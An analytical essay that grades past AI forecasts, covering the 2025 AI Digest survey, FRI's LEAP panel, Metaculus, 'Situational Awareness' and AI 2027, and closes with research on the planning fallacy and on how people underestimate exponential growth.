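In a larger survey, AI Digest, a project of Sage, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people about twelve months earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares the median forecasts with the results. Participants could also give an 80% range, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained the result.

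| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
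| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The five benchmark forecasts were good overall. Their 80% ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average. This is weaker evidence of calibration than one might expect from the number of participants, because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome.

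The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a score of about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median from those who answered afterwards was around 10% too high. The combined forecast was within one percentage point of the result.

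Individual rankings also depended on when people answered. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that its own Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of the 413 people on the leaderboard but eighth among the 138 who answered before o3. Two of his colleagues came tenth and 16th. Another colleague, Lifland, kept his own entry anonymous because he decided the verdicts and chose the scoring method. The project named only staff who agreed to it, so those named may have ranked higher than the staff as a whole.

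The largest error was in revenue. The figures are annualised, meaning December's revenue multiplied by twelve, but the organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' combined revenue actually started at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the starting figure, which would have given about $22 billion if the starting figure had been correct. Measured by log error, about half of the miss came from the outdated figure and half from expecting too little growth.

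The participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these medians is 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

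The respondents were unusually bullish about AI. Most had come to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected them later, so a good one-year benchmark forecast is little reason to trust someone's view of when human-level AI will arrive.

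Metaculus put several of the same questions on its own site, where its *AI survey* shows forecasts of $19.7 billion for revenue and 52.3% for OSWorld. The revenue forecast was better than the survey's median, and the OSWorld forecast was worse. Only three or four people had answered each question, too few to count as a crowd.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Cotra came third in the survey. She entered her forecasts on December 13, 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She graded them herself in Planned Obsolescence. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the result was about $30.5 billion.

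She first thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which was about $17 billion and would have made her forecast almost exactly right. She then realised that she had simply multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so she still counted the forecast as a bad miss. With a starting figure of $6.4 billion, the same growth would have given about $24 billion, and she concluded that she might have been only somewhat too low.

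She gave medians for the end of 2026 and, for some questions, her 20th and 80th percentiles. The ECI, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Measure | Median | Range | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | at least 16 hours (May) |
| ECI | 169 | – | 167 (September) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110bn | $60bn to $300bn | about $135bn without xAI (July to September) |

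METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra foresaw this problem and put her 80th percentile at a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately. Unless METR adds harder tasks, it may be impossible to tell whether her median was too high or too low.

Her ECI forecast was almost exactly what the trend implied. The top score was 154 when she wrote and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, so the forecast looks good, but simply extending the trend would have done as well.

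Her revenue forecast was probably too low again. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the forecast's accuracy depends on December's revenue. If the reports are roughly right, the two companies' revenue had passed her median months early but was still well within her range.

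She also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. She expected to get about four out of five right in each group, so the results will help test her calibration. For tasks that are hard to judge, she plans to rely on friends who know the current systems well.

One of the tasks she thought AI probably wouldn't manage was writing a mathematics or theoretical computer science paper from scratch that a top journal could publish. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Her prediction is probably wrong, since a single manuscript good enough for a top journal would disprove it. At 80% confidence, she should expect one prediction in five to be wrong.

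### The institute's panel since 2025

FRI now runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters about the future of AI. Most of the questions are still open, but benchmark scores have already exceeded some of the forecasts.

In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the highest score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Because the forecasts were for the highest score reached, the 2030 result can't be lower than 33%.

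The test had only 15 problems, however, so GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five. The 95% Wilson interval for that score is 15% to 58%. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem. According to a note with the institute's article, three of them had solved different problems, so together they had already solved 20%. The benchmark's problem set also changes over time, which gives models several chances at an unusually favourable set. The median expert's forecast was clearly too low, but a question about the best score on such a small test favours high forecasts.

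From April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in four attempts out of five. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median and only about 20 minutes below the other two. METR released more figures in June but didn't consider them robust.

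These medians are close to what the older trend would give. If horizons doubled every seven months, as in that trend, 1.5 hours in April would become about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which matches the experts' figure. If they doubled every four months, as several organisations estimated in 2026, the result would be about 6.4 hours. The panel may have been extending a trend that had already changed. But most of the surprise came from a single new model, and another strong model might not come out before the deadline.

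Superforecasters are also no longer always more cautious than experts. In the same survey, their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Over the previous nine months, they had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 more than the experts had.

LEAP uses its own panel to settle questions that no benchmark can answer. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) will count AGI as existing if more than half the panel agrees that it does. This gives a vague question a definite answer, but participants then have to forecast other people's opinions as well as the technology. Such questions are also easy to misreport. The discussion under FRI's *Introducing LEAP* shows that FRI had to revise its first LEAP report after readers objected to how it had presented one of them.

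### Metaculus and AI forecasters

Metaculus has analysed its own record on 64 yes/no questions about AI and 88 AI questions whose answers are numbers or dates. Its Community Prediction is the median of users' forecasts. Its Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and then moves the result closer to 0% or 100%. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Forecast | Brier score, yes/no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
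|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline is 50% for every yes/no question and an even spread over all possible answers for other questions. The community's skill relative to this baseline was 0.17 on yes/no questions and 0.44 on numerical ones.

Metaculus published the analysis after a critic claimed that its AI forecasts were "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237. That score came from a small subset of the questions, and 0.207 is clearly better. Metaculus also ran a simulation in which the community's probabilities were perfectly calibrated. The score was still worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time, so a mediocre Brier score can simply mean that the questions were hard.

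The comparison with 50% is still a weak test. If 30% of the questions had resolved Yes, someone who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the community. An even spread over the allowed range is also easy to beat, because question writers usually include some very unlikely values. Metaculus averages a forecast's score over the whole time a question is open, so these figures mix long horizons with very short ones.

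Moving forecasts towards the extremes seems to improve accuracy on yes/no questions and reduce it on other questions. One of the analysis's authors explained in a comment that the community had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions about AI, and that the adjustment increased this overconfidence.

AI systems now compete with these crowds. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd, though Lu says only that they "ostensibly" surpassed it, and they did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that one system, built by Cassi, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket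 and a platform run by RAND.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the conclusion, repeating its objection to the superforecasters' old answers and adding doubts about the choice of questions. It had also pointed out that the resolved questions tend to have the shortest horizons. Many are about things like stock prices and interest rates. A system could do well on them and still be poor at predicting a new model's benchmark score two years ahead.

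Superforecasters may have underestimated AI here too. In February 2026 the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to beat the human benchmark on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. If FRI is right about parity, AI had roughly matched the benchmark within months, though the forecast was for AI to beat it. Many of the forecasters had also warned that the test's design favoured AI.

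### How accuracy changes with the horizon

Forecasts usually get worse as the horizon lengthens, but how much worse depends on the kind of error. If a forecaster has the growth rate wrong by the same amount every year, the log error after two years is twice the log error after one. If the yearly errors are independent, the two-year error is only about 1.4 times as large on average, because some of the yearly errors cancel out.

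Steinhardt's contest allows a direct comparison of forecasting horizons, because people forecast the June 2023 MATH score at two different times. In 2021, almost two years ahead, the Hypermind crowd expected 21%. In July 2022, about a year ahead, Steinhardt expected slightly more than the actual 69.6%. His forecast was more accurate mainly because Minerva's result had appeared two weeks before he published it. If he had published in mid-June, also about a year ahead, his forecast would probably have been far too low.

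The superforecasters in FRI's tournament had the same problem. In the first stage, many of them missed Minerva's result, and they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts considerably by the final stage a few months later. In the survey for 2025, o3 had a similar effect within weeks. Whether an AI benchmark forecast was made before or after the latest jump can matter more than whether it looks one or two years ahead.

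Forecasts of chip sales show a similar pattern. The error in TECHCET's forecasts from February 2024 grew slowly until memory prices rose sharply, then became much larger.

Studies of older technology forecasts cover many more cases. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of forecasts, such as their source and subject. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, and so were those based on quantitative methods, which fits the strong performance of simple trends in FRI's tournament. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods were better for predicting when.

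Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. But most of the errors in the benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were underestimates. In the survey for 2025, the median was again too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only barely on two of them. The benchmark forecasts all covered a few benchmarks during one period of very fast progress, so they aren't enough to conclude that forecasters generally underestimate the speed of AI progress.

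Forecasting tournaments have mostly tested short horizons. From 2011 to 2015, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies sponsored a tournament which showed that tracking accuracy can identify people and methods that clearly beat a baseline. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It argues that people need to know whose short-term forecasts are reliable before deciding how much weight to give their longer-term ones.

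It isn't clear that short-run accuracy will help much with that. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, which will show whether the people who were accurate after three years are also accurate after eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

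## Long essays and scenarios graded after a year or two

Tournament forecasters answer questions written beforehand, but someone grading a long scenario has to write the questions afterwards by deciding which sentences count as predictions. The scenario usually doesn't give each prediction its own probability, and many of the predictions depend on each other.

Graders have assessed three such texts several times. Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published "AI 2027", a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain.

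### Claims that depend on each other

A single sentence can contain several claims. Kokotajlo predicted that the chip shortage would start to ease in 2024 because the industry would have had time to build "lots of new fabs" (chip factories), not because demand had fallen. A grader could count this as one claim or as three: that the shortage would start to ease in 2024, that demand would stay high, and that new factories would be the cause. For most chips, the shortage eased before 2024 because demand fell, so both the date and the explanation were wrong. AI accelerators were still scarce in 2024.

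*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists the prediction about new chip factories among the scenario's worst. The evaluation identifies seven new factories that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

A grader who scores each sentence separately can also give several marks for one insight. Kokotajlo wrote that in 2024 companies would fine-tune existing models instead of training bigger ones, that nothing substantially bigger would appear, and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. All three predictions follow from the idea that models would stop growing for a while.

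The three claims could also fail together. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 in mid-2024. The low end of Epoch AI's estimates for that run is 40,000 H100 chips for 90 days, which would give about 1.2 × 10^26 operations if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. That is still more than twice Kokotajlo's figure, though outsiders didn't see the model until 2025.

A scenario will also probably move too fast if its writer always chooses the most likely next step, as commenters under *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) pointed out. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. If the writer chooses the most likely time for each step, the story takes 15 months. But the average is 27 months, and the chance that all five steps take three months is only 8%. Lifland replied that he and his colleagues had partly worked this way on AI 2027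 but had also tried to make the whole story plausible.

### "What 2026 Looks Like" after three years

The evaluation covers the scenario's sections on 2022 to 2024, so the horizons are about one, two and three years. Its author found 33 claims by hand, and o3-mini, the language model he tested, found two he had missed, so the results table has 35.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Fully right |
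|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The published totals for the middle two columns of verdicts are 8 and 6, but the yearly counts add up to 9 and 7. The published totals would fit a list of 33 claims, so the author probably added the two missed claims later without updating the totals.

With half credit for the unclear claims, the hit rate is 67%. The rate fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected with a longer horizon, but the 95% Wilson intervals (45% to 94% and 23% to 67%) overlap, so the fall could be chance. Kokotajlo also presented the scenario as one way things might go, so scoring it as a forecast is a fairly strict test of the later years.

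Each claim also received a correctness score from 0 to 2, and the scores averaged 1.43. The counts in the table give an average of 1.34, so the 1.43 may come from a different version of the scores. Multiplying each claim's correctness score by its difficulty, rated from 1 to 5, gave an average of 3.37 out of a possible 10.

Dividing 3.37 by 1.43 gives a difficulty of about 2.4 for the claims that earned the credit, between "expert consensus" (2) and "speculative but on trend" (3). Much of the credit therefore came from claims that would not have surprised informed people in 2021, though one grader chose the difficulty scores in 2025, when it was hard to ignore what had happened since.

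The evaluation compares these scores with those of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whom an earlier report by the research group Arb graded on the same scales. Asimov averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 after weighting for difficulty. Dividing the second score by the first again shows that his credit came from harder claims, with an average difficulty of about 3.0. His predictions also looked 36 years ahead on average, and different people graded the two writers, so the comparison is weak evidence of which of them was the better forecaster.

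The scenario's technical claims seemed more accurate than its claims about society, and on the whole it underestimated AI. One wrong prediction was that hype about chatbots would begin to fade in 2024. When asked what he would change, Kokotajlo said he would put less emphasis on AI that plays video games. He has also acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The newsletter Second Thoughts cited this in a review of AI 2027, and Kokotajlo explained that his comment was about the older scenario.

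### "Situational Awareness" after one and two years

Nathan Delisle checked the essay's numbers against public data in June 2025. In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) evaluated a wider range of claims in March 2026, using Anthropic's Claude for the analysis and Google's Gemini to criticise it. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, published in June 2026, also used Claude to gather evidence and drew on both earlier evaluations, so agreement between the three is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

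| | Delisle, one year | Harris, 21 months | Scorecard, two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms | Roughly on trend | Algorithms ahead | On track |
| Spending | On trend | Ahead | On track, exceeded |
| AI revenue | Several months behind | Somewhat behind | Behind, but not in the tally |
| Open models | – | Missed | Wrong |

Aschenbrenner expected training compute to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, and better algorithms to contribute as much again. In the scorecard, Delisle found the pace of compute growth "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the predicted line. This support is weaker than it looks, because that margin equals a whole year of predicted growth in compute, so a model could be a year behind schedule and still fit.

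The evidence on spending is stronger. The essay's path implied about $300 billion of AI investment in 2025, and four American companies alone planned to spend about $320 billion that year, though not all of it on AI. The largest cluster of chips, however, was behind the trend, which implied about 300,000 accelerators by mid-2025. The largest training runs Delisle could verify used 100,000 to 150,000. The scorecard doesn't include cluster size, so this shortfall doesn't affect its tally.

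Of the eight predictions in that tally, three are on track, one is wrong, two are open and two are too early to judge. The open ones are that AI will do an AI researcher's work by 2027 and that the American government will start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The two that are too early to judge are about superintelligence and the rapid self-improvement of AI that would lead to it.

The three predictions rated "on track" are 75% of the four judged and 38% of all eight, but neither figure is a hit rate because the predictions haven't resolved. One of the three is that models will outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. The scorecard cites benchmark scores as support, including about 83% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. But it also says the verdict would change to wrong if models still couldn't complete most entry-level tasks without human cleanup by the end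 of 2026. If that is the real test, the benchmark scores don't show that the prediction is on track.

### Whether later revenue changes the verdict

Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. In March Harris put the best available figure at $60 billion. Harris first called revenue "his clearest miss" but softened this after a commenter objected that the forecast was off by less than a factor of two and wasn't yet due. In June the scorecard still listed revenue as behind but left it out of the tally. That was generous to Aschenbrenner, since counting it as wrong would have given three predictions on track and two wrong.

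Revenue then grew quickly. According to press reports, Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's passed $40 billion by mid-August. Their combined total therefore passed $100 billion within about six weeks of mid-2026, without counting Google, Microsoft or anyone else. If the forecast covered the whole industry, it was probably right, or at worst a few weeks late, so "behind" is no longer a fair verdict.

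The forecast was wrong if it was about a single company. No AI developer was known to have reached $100 billion in revenue by the end of September, when OpenAI was reportedly near $70 billion. Delisle seems to have read the forecast as being about one company, since he compared its first step, $10 billion by early 2025, with Microsoft's AI revenue of $13 billion.

The forecast's growth rate was more accurate than its dollar figure, which was too high for one company but about right for two combined. According to Delisle, the essay had revenue doubling every six months from about $2 billion in February 2024. That gives $64 billion in August 2026, almost exactly what Anthropic reportedly had.

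### The dispute over open models

The only prediction the scorecard marks "wrong" is that open-source models would fade while secret algorithms gave the United States a lasting advantage. The scorecard's author estimates that the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max are three to six months behind the best closed models, at a fraction of the price. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also made advances in model design.

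The very best models are still closed, which a defender of the essay could cite in its favor. The scorecard's author accepts this but grades the broader claim, because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on it. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their models and algorithms like state secrets, but secrecy matters much less if rivals can download something similar a few months later.

Another possible defence is that Chinese companies allegedly caught up partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The scorecard's author finds the allegations credible but thinks they make the original prediction look worse, since an advantage that others can cheaply copy won't last. This seems right unless the leading companies find a way to block distillation.

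One commenter argued that the prediction missed, but not clearly, because open models were still far behind and investors evidently believed that closed companies had an advantage. The scorecard's author conceded that "open models fade" and "closed models have no lasting advantage" are different claims. High investment shows that being first is valuable, which could be true even if the lead lasts only a few months.

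Three separate verdicts would be clearer. The prediction was wrong that open models would fade, but right that the best models would stay closed. Whether a lead of a few months matters in a contest between countries is unsettled, and the answer depends partly on how one measures the lead. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) cites an analysis of Epoch's Capabilities Index for the gap between Chinese and American models. One copy of the update puts the gap at about seven months and another at about four. According to the second copy, its figure is probably too low, because no Chinese model seemed to match Claude Mythos Preview.

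The scorecard lists two conditions for reopening the verdict. Either the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations in a row, or open models turn out to depend heavily on distillation and someone blocks it permanently. Publishing such conditions is good practice, but the first is demanding, because the gap could triple from six months without changing the verdict of "wrong".

### AI 2027 and the pace ratio

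AI 2027 contains more numbers than the other two texts, so its authors can ask how fast events are moving compared with the story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each metric a pace ratio. A ratio of 1 means that progress matches the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. For a level that the real world has already reached, the calculation is simple:

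pace ratio = time the scenario allowed / time it actually took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, roughly two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at a little over 40% of the predicted pace. Lifland later gave the project's figure as 44%.

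A private company's official valuation changes only when investors agree on a new price, so it moves in jumps. By spring 2026 Lifland thought valuations were about on trend, based on private-market share prices that valued OpenAI and Anthropic slightly above the scenario's $1 trillion. A commenter who preferred official figures used OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion and thought it was behind trend.

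The project had 15 numerical predictions to grade at the end of 2025, a horizon of up to nine months. The results depend heavily on what it averages or singles out:

| What is counted | Pace compared with the scenario |
|---|---|
| Average of categories | 58% to 66% |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 75% |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, curve as first published | 66% |
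| METR's 80% time horizon, corrected curve | 104% |
| OpenAI's valuation | 44% |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | 17% |

The project's headline figure of about 65% is based on category averages. Counting each prediction equally gives a higher result because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. For example, if those seven averaged 100% and the other eight averaged 53%, the mean of all 15 would be 75%. With computing power as one of five equally weighted categories, the average would be 62%. The category method is easier to trust because it is less flattering, and the project prefers it because it considers computing power a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do.

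The two figures for time horizons come from the same METR data. The project's original graph contained an error, and the corrected curve rises more slowly. If the forecast is graded on what a careful reader would have understood in April 2025, the published graph is the prediction and 66% is the right grade. The corrected curve is a better test of the model behind the forecast.

The 17% figure can mislead because it measures progress from the project's earlier estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in April 2025, which the project now thinks was too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.30 to 1.48 and the latest estimate is 1.33. Measured progress is then 0.03 out of 0.18, or 17%. But if the true starting point was 1.15, the speed-up has risen by 0.18, the predicted amount.

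Second Thoughts had cited the 17% to argue that the most important part of the forecast was far behind schedule, and corrected its article after Kokotajlo and Lifland explained this. The objection is still partly valid, because a lower starting point leaves more progress to make. The estimates are also very uncertain, since they rely mostly on surveys and judgement. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers took longer when they could use AI.

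The scenario puts the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029, if every later step slips in the same proportion. The project itself expects growth in computing power to slow, and its adjusted range is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

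A ratio below 1 is also not very surprising because, according to Lifland, the scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts when they published it, though close to what most of them considered the most likely timing.

### What the ratio leaves out

The project judged most of the scenario's descriptive claims to be on pace, but these are easier to satisfy, and the project says some were already true when the scenario was published. Readers also objected that one claim said companies would update their models "frequently" without saying how often. The scenario gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months. The project thinks the real lead is zero to two months, but it didn't name the leading company.

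Another reader disputed the verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track. The verdict was based on OpenAI and Anthropic tightening their official risk levels. Those changes were partly precautions, since Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, with a single best estimate of about 75%. Some of the increase may come from changes in method. The project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which was far off. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, would rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The project also dropped the computing predictions for late 2025, which were mostly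 accurate, so the net effect of these changes on the estimate is unclear.

Revenue growth had sped up. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion a year in 2026, and according to press reports both Anthropic and OpenAI had passed that by the end of September. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how much the public cares about AI. The project's chosen survey showed no movement toward the predicted level, although the project's team thinks AI has become much more prominent and that it may have picked the wrong measure.

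The project also counts the scenario's account of China in mid-2026 as a miss. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, but nothing like that seems to have happened. The project calculates the pace ratio only from numerical predictions, so this miss doesn't lower it, and a scenario could score close to 100% while getting its politics wrong.

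### Outside graders of AI 2027

Six months after the AI 2027 scenario came out, *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, "weeks, not months" late. The scenario's prediction for OSWorld, a test of using a computer, was 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September, and another system reached 70% a few days later. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.5 reached 82%, against the predicted 85%.

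Commenters used the same results to argue that progress was 20% to 60% slower than predicted. A one-month delay was large for a forecast that had looked only four or five months ahead. One commenter calculated that the best SWE-bench score had risen by two points a month instead of three, which is a third slower. The commenter also questioned whether the 82% should count, because it came from letting the model make several attempts in parallel and choosing the best. The project's own grading used 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, whereas the outside check gave the same model 80%.

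The OSWorld result was also disputed, because the benchmark's makers had replaced it with a corrected version after the scenario came out. One model's score rose from 28% to 36% on the new version while another's fell from 38% to 31%, so no simple adjustment can convert the old prediction into one for the new version.

"A third slower" can mean two things. In the check, it meant that everything would take a third longer, which moves an event 21 months away to 28 months, or August 2027. But if progress runs at two-thirds of the predicted speed, the event takes 50% longer and arrives after about 31 months, in November 2027.

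The *AI 2027 Tracker*, which an independent grader published a year after the AI 2027 scenario, divides the scenario into 53 predictions. It counts 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track, together 51% of the total. The grader found that predictions about computing power and benchmark scores were mostly behind schedule, while several about security came true early. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. AI 2027 had predicted that kind of hacking ability for early 2027, about a year later than it appeared.

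## Biases in making and grading predictions

A scenario such as AI 2027 can be too early about some things and too late about others, and these errors can have different causes. Psychologists have measured several of these causes in experiments, but mostly with students or online volunteers and on subjects far from AI, so it isn't always clear which of them explain the track records of AI and chip forecasters.

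### Dates that are too early

People usually expect to finish their own projects sooner than they do, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would hand it in. On average the students expected to take 33.9 days, but those who finished took 55.5. Only 30% met their best estimate, and four still hadn't finished when the records ended two semesters later.

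This probably happens because people imagine the steps to finishing a project and forget how earlier ones went. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting, an average of 71% of the students' thoughts were about future plans, 3% about possible problems and 1% about past problems.

In another experiment, 123 students predicted when they would finish a computer exercise that took about an hour. One group got no special instructions. A second group recalled how similar assignments had gone before predicting. A third group did this too, but also had to describe how they might finish this exercise as close to the deadline as usual.

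| Group | Predicted | Actual | Finished by the predicted time | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected them to this one | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

The third group's predictions were no longer too early on average, but they were just as far from the actual finish times. The group's hit rate was twice as high because its members chose later dates, not because they knew more about when they would finish. Someone who predicts chip launches could also raise their hit rate by choosing later dates.

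The usual correction is reference class forecasting. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the method, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo proposed in 2003. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed and compares the new project with them. A customer waiting for an accelerator could list how late each of the designer's last ten accelerators was. If three were more than six months late, a reasonable starting estimate is a 30% chance that the next one will be too.

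Buehler and colleagues found the planning fallacy only when people predicted their own completion times. Observers who predicted when another student would finish guessed too late. The fallacy may therefore help explain why Intel and Nvidia missed dates for their own products, but it is a less obvious explanation for why outsiders expect robots or agents too soon. Outsiders might make a similar mistake if they imagine each step going smoothly, but the experiments didn't test this.

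### Quantities that are too low

Suppose sales of a chip doubled this year, from 100 to 200. Someone who expects them to rise by another 100 each year will forecast 300 for next year and 400 for the year after. If sales keep doubling, they will reach 400 and then 800, so the forecast will be 25% too low after one year and 50% too low after two.

Many people underestimate exponential growth. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases in the country on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

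In another of their experiments, all participants were told the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days. Those who estimated the number at three-day intervals gave figures for day 15 that were 173% higher than those from participants who estimated only day 15. A chip forecaster can use the same method by estimating a figure for each quarter instead of only the last one.

Describing growth differently also helps. *Intuition and exponential growth* compares people given a daily growth rate with others given the equivalent doubling time.

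| Growth as described | Median answer | Correct answer | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |

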